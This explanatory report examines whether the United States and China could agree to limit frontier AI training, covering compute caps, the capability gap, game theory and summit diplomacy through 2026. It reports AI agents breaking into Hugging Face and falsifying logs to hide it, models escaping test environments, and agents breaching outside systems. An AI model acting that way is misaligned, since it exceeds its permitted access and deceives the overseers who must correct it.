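# Would the United States and China Agree to Restrict Frontier AI Training?

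## What would an agreement restrict, and who would have to accept it?

Frontier AI training is the computation that produces AI systems more capable than any that exist. Companies in the United States and China do nearly all of it. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published proposals for governments to limit this training by agreement. The most ambitious would have the two countries lead a halt lasting decades. Neither government has accepted such a limit, and each cites the other's progress as a reason not to slow down.

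### What a training run takes

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to an input. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computation that adjusts those numbers by a learning method. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from an enormous body of data. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computation adjusts its weights to favor whatever led to success. If an agreement covered only pre-training, developers could still improve their existing models through post-training.

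The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that it takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates about 2×10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 and, more speculatively, 5×10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 of 2025. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision Scher and colleagues use. At half that speed, one chip would need about 32,000 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. A hundred thousand chips would need about four months, provided they had very fast connections and enough electricity and cooling. At 2025 prices, that many chips cost roughly $3 billion, not including the building.

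That expense is why so few firms can do it. Charlie Andrade, in a student prize essay for China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations across both countries have frontier chips and models. He names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. By contrast, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes three leading American firms competing with a changing group of dozens in China. If Gul is right, Beijing could not bind its industry by summoning a fixed list of chief executives. Computing power is divided far less evenly than the number of firms, with the United States having roughly 16 times as much for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

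### Why anyone would restrict it

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Loss of control could lead to either, though a small or contained case might not. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely or how near these outcomes are. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. There are no past cases to check these opinions against.

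A different worry is that one state could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on its rivals. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, is most often named as a possible source of such a lead. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they expect loss of control, but they also accept that whoever built a superintelligence that worked as intended might gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power.

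The two worries give governments different reasons to sign. A government that fears only that its rival will gain a decisive advantage wants the rival to stop, and may agree to stop too in exchange. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to stop its own laboratories whatever the rival does, although this would not protect it from a disaster abroad.

### From a hotline to a halt

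The mildest agreement would require each government to tell the other about serious AI accidents. Andrade proposes a working-level channel, modeled on the Cold War hotlines, for incidents in military command systems that use AI, and thinks it would need only one empowered official on each side. Engineers from both countries could also exchange testing methods and agree on how to measure, for example, whether a model can help with a cyberattack. They already draft AI standards together in an international committee, so this step would require little new organization. Neither measure would forbid anything, so laboratories could continue to train whatever models they liked.

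An agreement could forbid certain uses or releases of AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a non-binding limit on use when they stated that a human being, not AI, should make any decision to use a nuclear weapon. Andrade would add tests before release to check that a model does not help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. A release limit would still let a company build a more capable system and use it in-house. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that holding models back for longer does not slow the growth of capabilities. A ban on publishing weights would also affect Chinese companies more, since most of them let anyone download their best models and the leading American companies do not.

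A conditional treaty would regulate training itself, but halt it only if a danger sign appeared. In the version that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, any developer whose training run exceeded a set amount of computation would have to undergo audits of its model, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could then pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Governments that disagree about whether the danger is real could both sign, because a government that expects no danger would not expect the treaty to cause a pause.

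If test results triggered a pause, a government with much to lose from it would have grounds to dispute almost any alarming result. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a test's wording can shift a model's score significantly, and that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not necessarily make a model dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals the same review covers, would require developers to show that a system is safe. They concede that no developer can fully do so at present. A treaty with that requirement would therefore come close to a ban.

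A training cap limits the computation that may go into one system, whatever the tests show, so it requires no judgement about danger. Published proposals for international thresholds run from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI), though many would trigger oversight rather than a prohibition. The level strongly affects who would accept a cap. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8×10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 4.2×10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, whereas GPT-4 had already passed 2×10^25 three years earlier. A cap at 10^25 would therefore restrict the leading American developers but leave much of Chinese industry room to grow, while a cap at 10^24 would restrict both.

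A fixed cap on training computation also limits capability less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve in a little over two years what takes 10^25 today. A single invention can bring faster gains than this trend. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold on its own.

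Hence the strongest kind of agreement, a full moratorium, has to restrict more than computation. Scher and colleagues drafted one article by article, with numbers that they describe as best guesses:

- No one may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Models that existed before the agreement may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.
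- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips, at full speed, would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.
- Researchers may not work on methods that advance towards superintelligence or that would undermine verification.

People could keep using existing AI systems, and work on specialised ones, such as self-driving cars, would continue. The halt would last until governments had good reason to think the danger had passed. The authors' suggested conditions for ending it include a research field with a years-long record of solving control problems, and they think this could take decades.

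The United States and China would make up the initial Executive Council of this arrangement, each with a veto. Both would have to consent, but that would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries made a pact without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Other states would therefore have to join or submit to pressure. At home, each government would have to impose the rules on its AI companies, on owners of large chip clusters, and on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills for the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement would have drawbacks, including the loss of the American technological lead, and as of mid-2025 they thought neither government was worried enough to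 agree.

### How far apart the two countries are

What each side would give up depends on the capability gap, meaning how far the leading country's best systems are ahead of the follower's. The most commonly cited figures instead compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This figure is a rough proxy for the gap between the countries only because Chinese companies have lately made many of the strongest open models. OpenAI and Google have also published open models, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

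UK AISI tested hacking skill alone in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, and its tests came too early to show whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed American models made in April 2026. Both studies also count from release dates, so they leave out any system a laboratory has not released.

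The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, has directly compared released models from the two countries. It ran 35 models through 16 benchmarks and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. Although CAISI belongs to one of the rival governments, its estimate is more credible because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on.

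Later evidence mostly falls in the same range. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months between open and closed models on cyber tasks in October 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks the Chinese lag could reach nine months because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

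By contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both descriptions can be true, because percentage gaps shrink when models near the top of a test. In CAISI's data, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics benchmark, against 100% for the best American model, but 44% against 78% on a private test of software engineering. A lag of six to eight months is a fair estimate for released models.

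The lag might change if the leader stopped. Chinese laboratories save effort by following closely, through distillation and by copying methods that American firms have already proven. Without this, they would be 13 to 14 months behind, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington what lead would make American officials comfortable and found no one with a clear answer.

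### Two games

Game theory can explain why two governments might both prefer a halt and still not get one. In the table, each country either restrains its training or races. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters for the basic argument.

| | China restrains | China races |
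|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| **United States races** | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint, worth 3, to a mutual race, worth 1. The rest of the analysis depends on x, the value of racing while the other side holds back.

If x is 4, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint when China shows restraint. When China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it does better whatever the other side does. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and both get 1. That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint does not solve it unless something also changes the payoffs.

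Now suppose x is 2. Restraint is now the better choice if the other country shows restraint, but racing is still better if the other races. This is the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and it has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. If a country thinks the other will show restraint with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from restraint and xp + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better when p is greater than 1/(4 − x). When x is 2, the country needs to be more than 50% confident that the other will show restraint. When x is 2.9, it needs to be more than about 91% confident, which would be difficult for rivals.

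x is higher for a government that expects a decisive advantage from racing alone. It is lower for one that fears losing control of the AI, since a country racing alone may build a system that destroys it. The two governments need not hold the same beliefs. If x is 4 for one country and 2 for the other, the first will race regardless, and the second will see this and race too, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Even if the second country fears losing control, an agreement then requires threats, trade or some other pressure to lower x for the first.

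## What have the two governments agreed so far?

Between November 2023 and early December 2026, the United States and China announced agreements to hold talks on AI, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and keep humans in charge of certain military decisions. The military commitments go furthest, because they restrict how armed forces may use AI. None of the agreements announced in this period limits the training of AI systems.

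### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, this was the two countries' first high-level discussion of the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel between the two governments. The leaders authorized their officials to begin talks but set no rules for AI.

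Those talks opened in Geneva in May 2024 with a meeting that ended without an agreement. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US side, and several Chinese ministries and regulators took part in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls.

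This account may lean towards the American view, since the participant the newspaper names, Daniel Remler, led AI policy at the State Department. Geopolitechs offers the less hostile explanation that Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk, while Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done before. On either account, the Americans raised loss of control and the Chinese did not share their concern.

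In Lima in November 2024, shortly before Biden left office, he and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covers only that decision, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. A military could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or to advise the people who decide. Neither government had to give up a model or a chip. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the statement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on anything about AI.

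Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. After Geneva, the two governments went more than two years without another official exchange on AI (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. A senior American official said the White House wanted a channel like those it already had with China in other fields, but had not decided how formal to make it.

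There is good evidence that Mythos worried Washington. In an interview about the talks with China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed Mythos and said he expected similar jumps from Google and OpenAI. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that the Treasury was already helping the 11 largest American banks repair their software. The evidence for alarm in Beijing is thinner. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", but he connected this to their shortage of computing power, so they may have feared falling behind more than the model itself.

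Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Afterwards Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors (Brookings, 2026). The concern was misuse by criminals or terrorists, which a government can worry about without fearing that AI will escape human control.

On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. As reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua, he talked about promoting AI and improving its governance without naming a particular danger. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington initially issued no matching statement. The governments had therefore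 promised only to talk, which falls short of even the mildest agreement on the range from incident notice to moratorium.

The two governments also moved the talks to different officials. Diplomats and science officials handled the first round, but in 2026 trade negotiators mainly coordinated the talks, according to Reuters reporting cited by Fudan University. The Fudan analysis attributes the change to the fact that the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. It also predicts that the change will push the talks towards export controls. A quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks on AI safety.

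### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during a safety exercise, and the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

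The idea of an emergency channel predates these incidents. Xi had shown interest in one in 2023, and the White House was discussing one in May, two months before the attack. The incidents are concrete examples of what the channel might be for. The Australian breach is the closer example, because an American company's agent had entered another government's system. At Hugging Face, American agents attacked an American company, so Washington would have had less reason to call Beijing.

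Most claims linking the attack to the diplomacy come from commentators. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Li Yan, who directs technology and cybersecurity research at a Chinese state think tank, also cites models that broke out of their test environments, and argues in the commentary *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* that no country can handle such risks alone.

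Among officials, Bessent came closest to making the connection. By late September he was listing uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible topic for the dialogue, alongside the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. His protocol in May had concerned only non-state actors. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the summer's incidents broadened the American agenda.

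### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi's visit to Washington followed weeks of public argument about slowing AI down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for stricter regulation. Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

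Their trade teams nevertheless discussed AI in New York just before the summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

On 24 September, the day of the main talks, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China took the same position. According to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026), Xi said publicly that day that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" and proposed that they guard together against its misuse. He did not ask for slower development in these remarks, so they do not contradict Trump's claim, but they do not confirm it either.

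Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints most of it. China's State Council published its version the next day, and ChinaTechNews quotes the English text. The passages on AI are a few sentences long and nearly match.

| | White House fact sheet | State Council text |
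|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | Agreement to establish a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents |

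Neither passage mentions training, computing power, release, inspection, or Bessent's protocol for keeping models from non-state actors. The incident channel is the mildest kind of agreement in the range, and the governments had agreed only to create it.

The clearest disagreement is over what to call the technology. The White House fact sheet said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list, which Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) gives in full, does not include this point and uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

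The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could mislead readers of later agreements. Researchers who propose a ban on superintelligence exclude today's systems from the term, but the White House uses it for AI in general. The dialogue may therefore deal mainly with chatbots and hacking tools. The drafters of a future treaty limiting "super intelligence" would first have to say which meaning they intended.

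The Chinese release also includes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the plan separately from the AI dialogue and does not mention AI in connection with it.

Some Chinese scholars went further than either government. Diao Daming of Renmin University said in a state radio report, *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to manage the pace of AI development as well as its direction. Li also wrote of a joint way to control the pace, and described the current competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody will pause alone. Both comments appeared in media that follow official policy closely, so Beijing may tolerate the idea of a slower pace. But they are weak evidence of an offer from Beijing, because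 neither scholar was speaking for the government and the agreed results contain no such language.

### What the incident channel would need

A government can want a channel for communicating about AI incidents even if it does not expect AI to escape human control. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The scholar considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow measures, including communication about incidents.

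Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. For the channel to be of any use, the company has to notice and tell Washington. Officials there then have to judge the incident serious enough to report, and reach someone in Beijing who can explain it to China's leaders before they decide how to respond.

The governments have published very little about these steps. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

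Experts who spoke to VOA offered their own answers. Triolo thinks that each country would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both deliberate attacks using AI and research accidents. She thinks that both leaders should quickly hear about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

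Even a working channel would carry only what each government chose to disclose, so it could not show whether a country was secretly training a forbidden model. Its main value for a later training limit might be domestic, because a government that required its laboratories to report accidents would learn more about what they were building, which it would need to know to enforce a limit.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel quoted by VOA that September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

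### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, before leaving for China, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected the two sides to have a direct channel for serious incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the aim was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

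Sharing test methods would go slightly further than reporting accidents, but it would not require a company to hold back a model that failed the tests. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Bessent said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. At the summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. Xi again asked the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China had said in September that it wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, so the two governments also disagreed about who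 should write any rules.

The most substantial result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He also said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It is also much harder to hold either government to. Bessent's first phrase covers every military decision, while his second covers only "major" actions, a term he did not define. It is also unclear what a person must do to be "involved", and an officer who spends five seconds approving a machine's list of targets might qualify. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under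 wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations.

Chinese confirmation of the agreement is also weak. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for human control of AI in general and did not mention armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement belongs with the limits on how AI is used, but it is an oral understanding that one participant has described.

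Trump sounded more open to rules after the summit than in his Shenzhen speech. At a press conference on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He did not explain what the regulations would contain. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him saying that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent distinguished the military understanding from the race, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead". These comments suggest that the administration would accept some safety rules as long as the United States kept its lead.

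It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. VOA's report on the Shenzhen meeting, published the following week, mentions no session between officials. The governments may have counted Trump and Xi's own conversation as the round, as The Korea Times had expected in September (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Officials may also have met without publicity. The public record does not show that the incident channel had opened or that the two sides had exchanged any test methods. The next occasion for an announcement was the December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi would probably meet for the fourth time that year, according to The Straits Times.

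## What would the United States gain or lose by restraint?

The United States has the most to give up because it is ahead. A halt would stop American companies from building on a lead of roughly six to eight months and make the data centers they are constructing less profitable. In return, the country would gain time to make AI safer and, if China halted too, some assurance that China would not overtake it. The Trump administration has rejected that exchange, while the heads of several leading AI companies have asked for a milder version.

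### Why the administration wants to stay ahead

The military argument is that AI could compress decades of weapons development into a few years. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than a decade. At that speed, a one-year lead would be worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, and an eight-month lead nearly seven. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. The comparison holds only if AI speeds up weapons development that much and the leader keeps control of what it builds.

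Donald Trump reaches the same conclusion. In Ireland on 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, he said that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." According to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about "things that won't happen." He also suggested that winning would help address the risks. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax" in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive that month.

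A president who held these beliefs would be in the prisoner's dilemma, and even a reliable Chinese promise to stop would not persuade him.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this objection would disappear if China did pause. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) raises that possibility but concedes that Chinese cooperation might not change the American position at all. This less hopeful view has some support, since Bessent has also said that "nothing else would matter" if China led, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

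The economic stakes are easier to see than the military ones. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race," the Trump administration promised a "golden age" of prosperity and security. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach 2025) contrasts this goal of winning with the Biden administration's view that a country could lead in AI without the race ever ending. An endless race leaves more room for agreements along the way, because neither side expects a single final prize.

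Private investors have bet on rapid progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, with no Chinese equivalent. A training cap would hurt investors who had paid for the prospect of much better models, though the data centers would not become worthless, because companies could still use them to run and sell existing models. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion.

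By November, Trump had become more open to some rules. He told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that he did not "mind guardrails" and would work on them with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections. But he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no guardrails. He was wrong about China. Werbach notes that it has adopted AI laws more aggressively than the United States, including requirements for public chatbots, although the rules he describes do not cap training.

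Trump's condition is compatible with some forms of restraint. Testing models before release could satisfy it if the tests were quick. Even a simultaneous halt would leave the United States in first place on the day it began, provided China could not cheat. But The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump as saying days later in Shenzhen that he opposed "anything to control or stifle SI," which would clearly include a halt.

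### What a slowdown would buy

The country with the most capable AI systems will probably be the first to face any new dangers they bring. Agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic, also American, disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations. A lead offers some protection, since strong AI can help defend against AI that others build carelessly. But it does not protect a country from the systems its own laboratories build, and a faster race gives those laboratories less time to find faults.

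More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made this case in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They added that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same view among the leaders of the American labs.

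The letter's request is narrower than its name suggests. The signatories ask the American government to support international work on the technical and regulatory tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this means preparing to coordinate later, and that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. The letter does not specify how fast development should go or what would trigger a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, but they gave up little by doing so because it did not require them to delay anything.

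Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them, but that current models do behave in ways worth studying. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

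He gives two reasons for urgency. AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he fears this process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. This is one executive's forecast, and he does not derive it from a measured trend.

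His proposals make very different demands on China:

| Proposal | What it asks for | What depends on China |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | American support for developing the means to slow AI | Nothing yet, though the effort is meant to be international |
| Amodei's first step, September | Outside evaluators with lasting, employee-like access to each company | Nothing; Anthropic committed to it alone |
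| Amodei's second step, September | Shared standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies | No Chinese consent, but the American lead must survive |
| Amodei's third step, September | Agreements with China, beginning with narrow ones | Chinese consent and a way to check compliance |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | A wait before a new model may help build its successors | No Chinese consent; he relies on the American lead and on chip controls |

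None of this is a moratorium. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training," and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. His third step does include a full pause, though only as the last measure after a ban on AI help with biological weapons, testing before release, and a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He considers a global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

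The Indian Express also reports that Amodei does not want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese laboratories remain free to advance. Yet his second step would slow companies in democracies before China had agreed to anything. The two positions are consistent only if the slowdown delays those companies by less than their lead over China, or if other measures hold China back in the meantime.

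Amodei's November proposals give some idea of how much time restraint would take. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is roughly a tenth to a quarter of such a lead. Anthropic also keeps each new frontier model out of most research on its successors for 14 days, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every company. That wait would set progress back by less than 90 days, because staff could keep working with older models, but the delay would recur with every generation.

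China might not gain all the time that the United States gave up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. Astral Codex Ten argues that the United States has so much more computing power that moderate safety rules would be unlikely to decide the race. It is harder to say how long the United States could stop entirely, which depends on how quickly it would notice China catching up.

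A leader also has more bargaining power, because it can offer something its rival wants. Amodei thinks that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. But by his own timetable, dangerous agents could arrive within a year, so an agreement that needs three years of preparation could come too late to prevent them. In the near term, his plan therefore depends mostly on what the United States does at home.

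### Chip controls as caution or as racing

Export controls are the main way the United States already restrains AI development, though they target only China's. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Later rules changed the performance thresholds and restricted many more Chinese chip companies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that the rules also applied beyond American borders, involving Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the essential chipmaking machinery.

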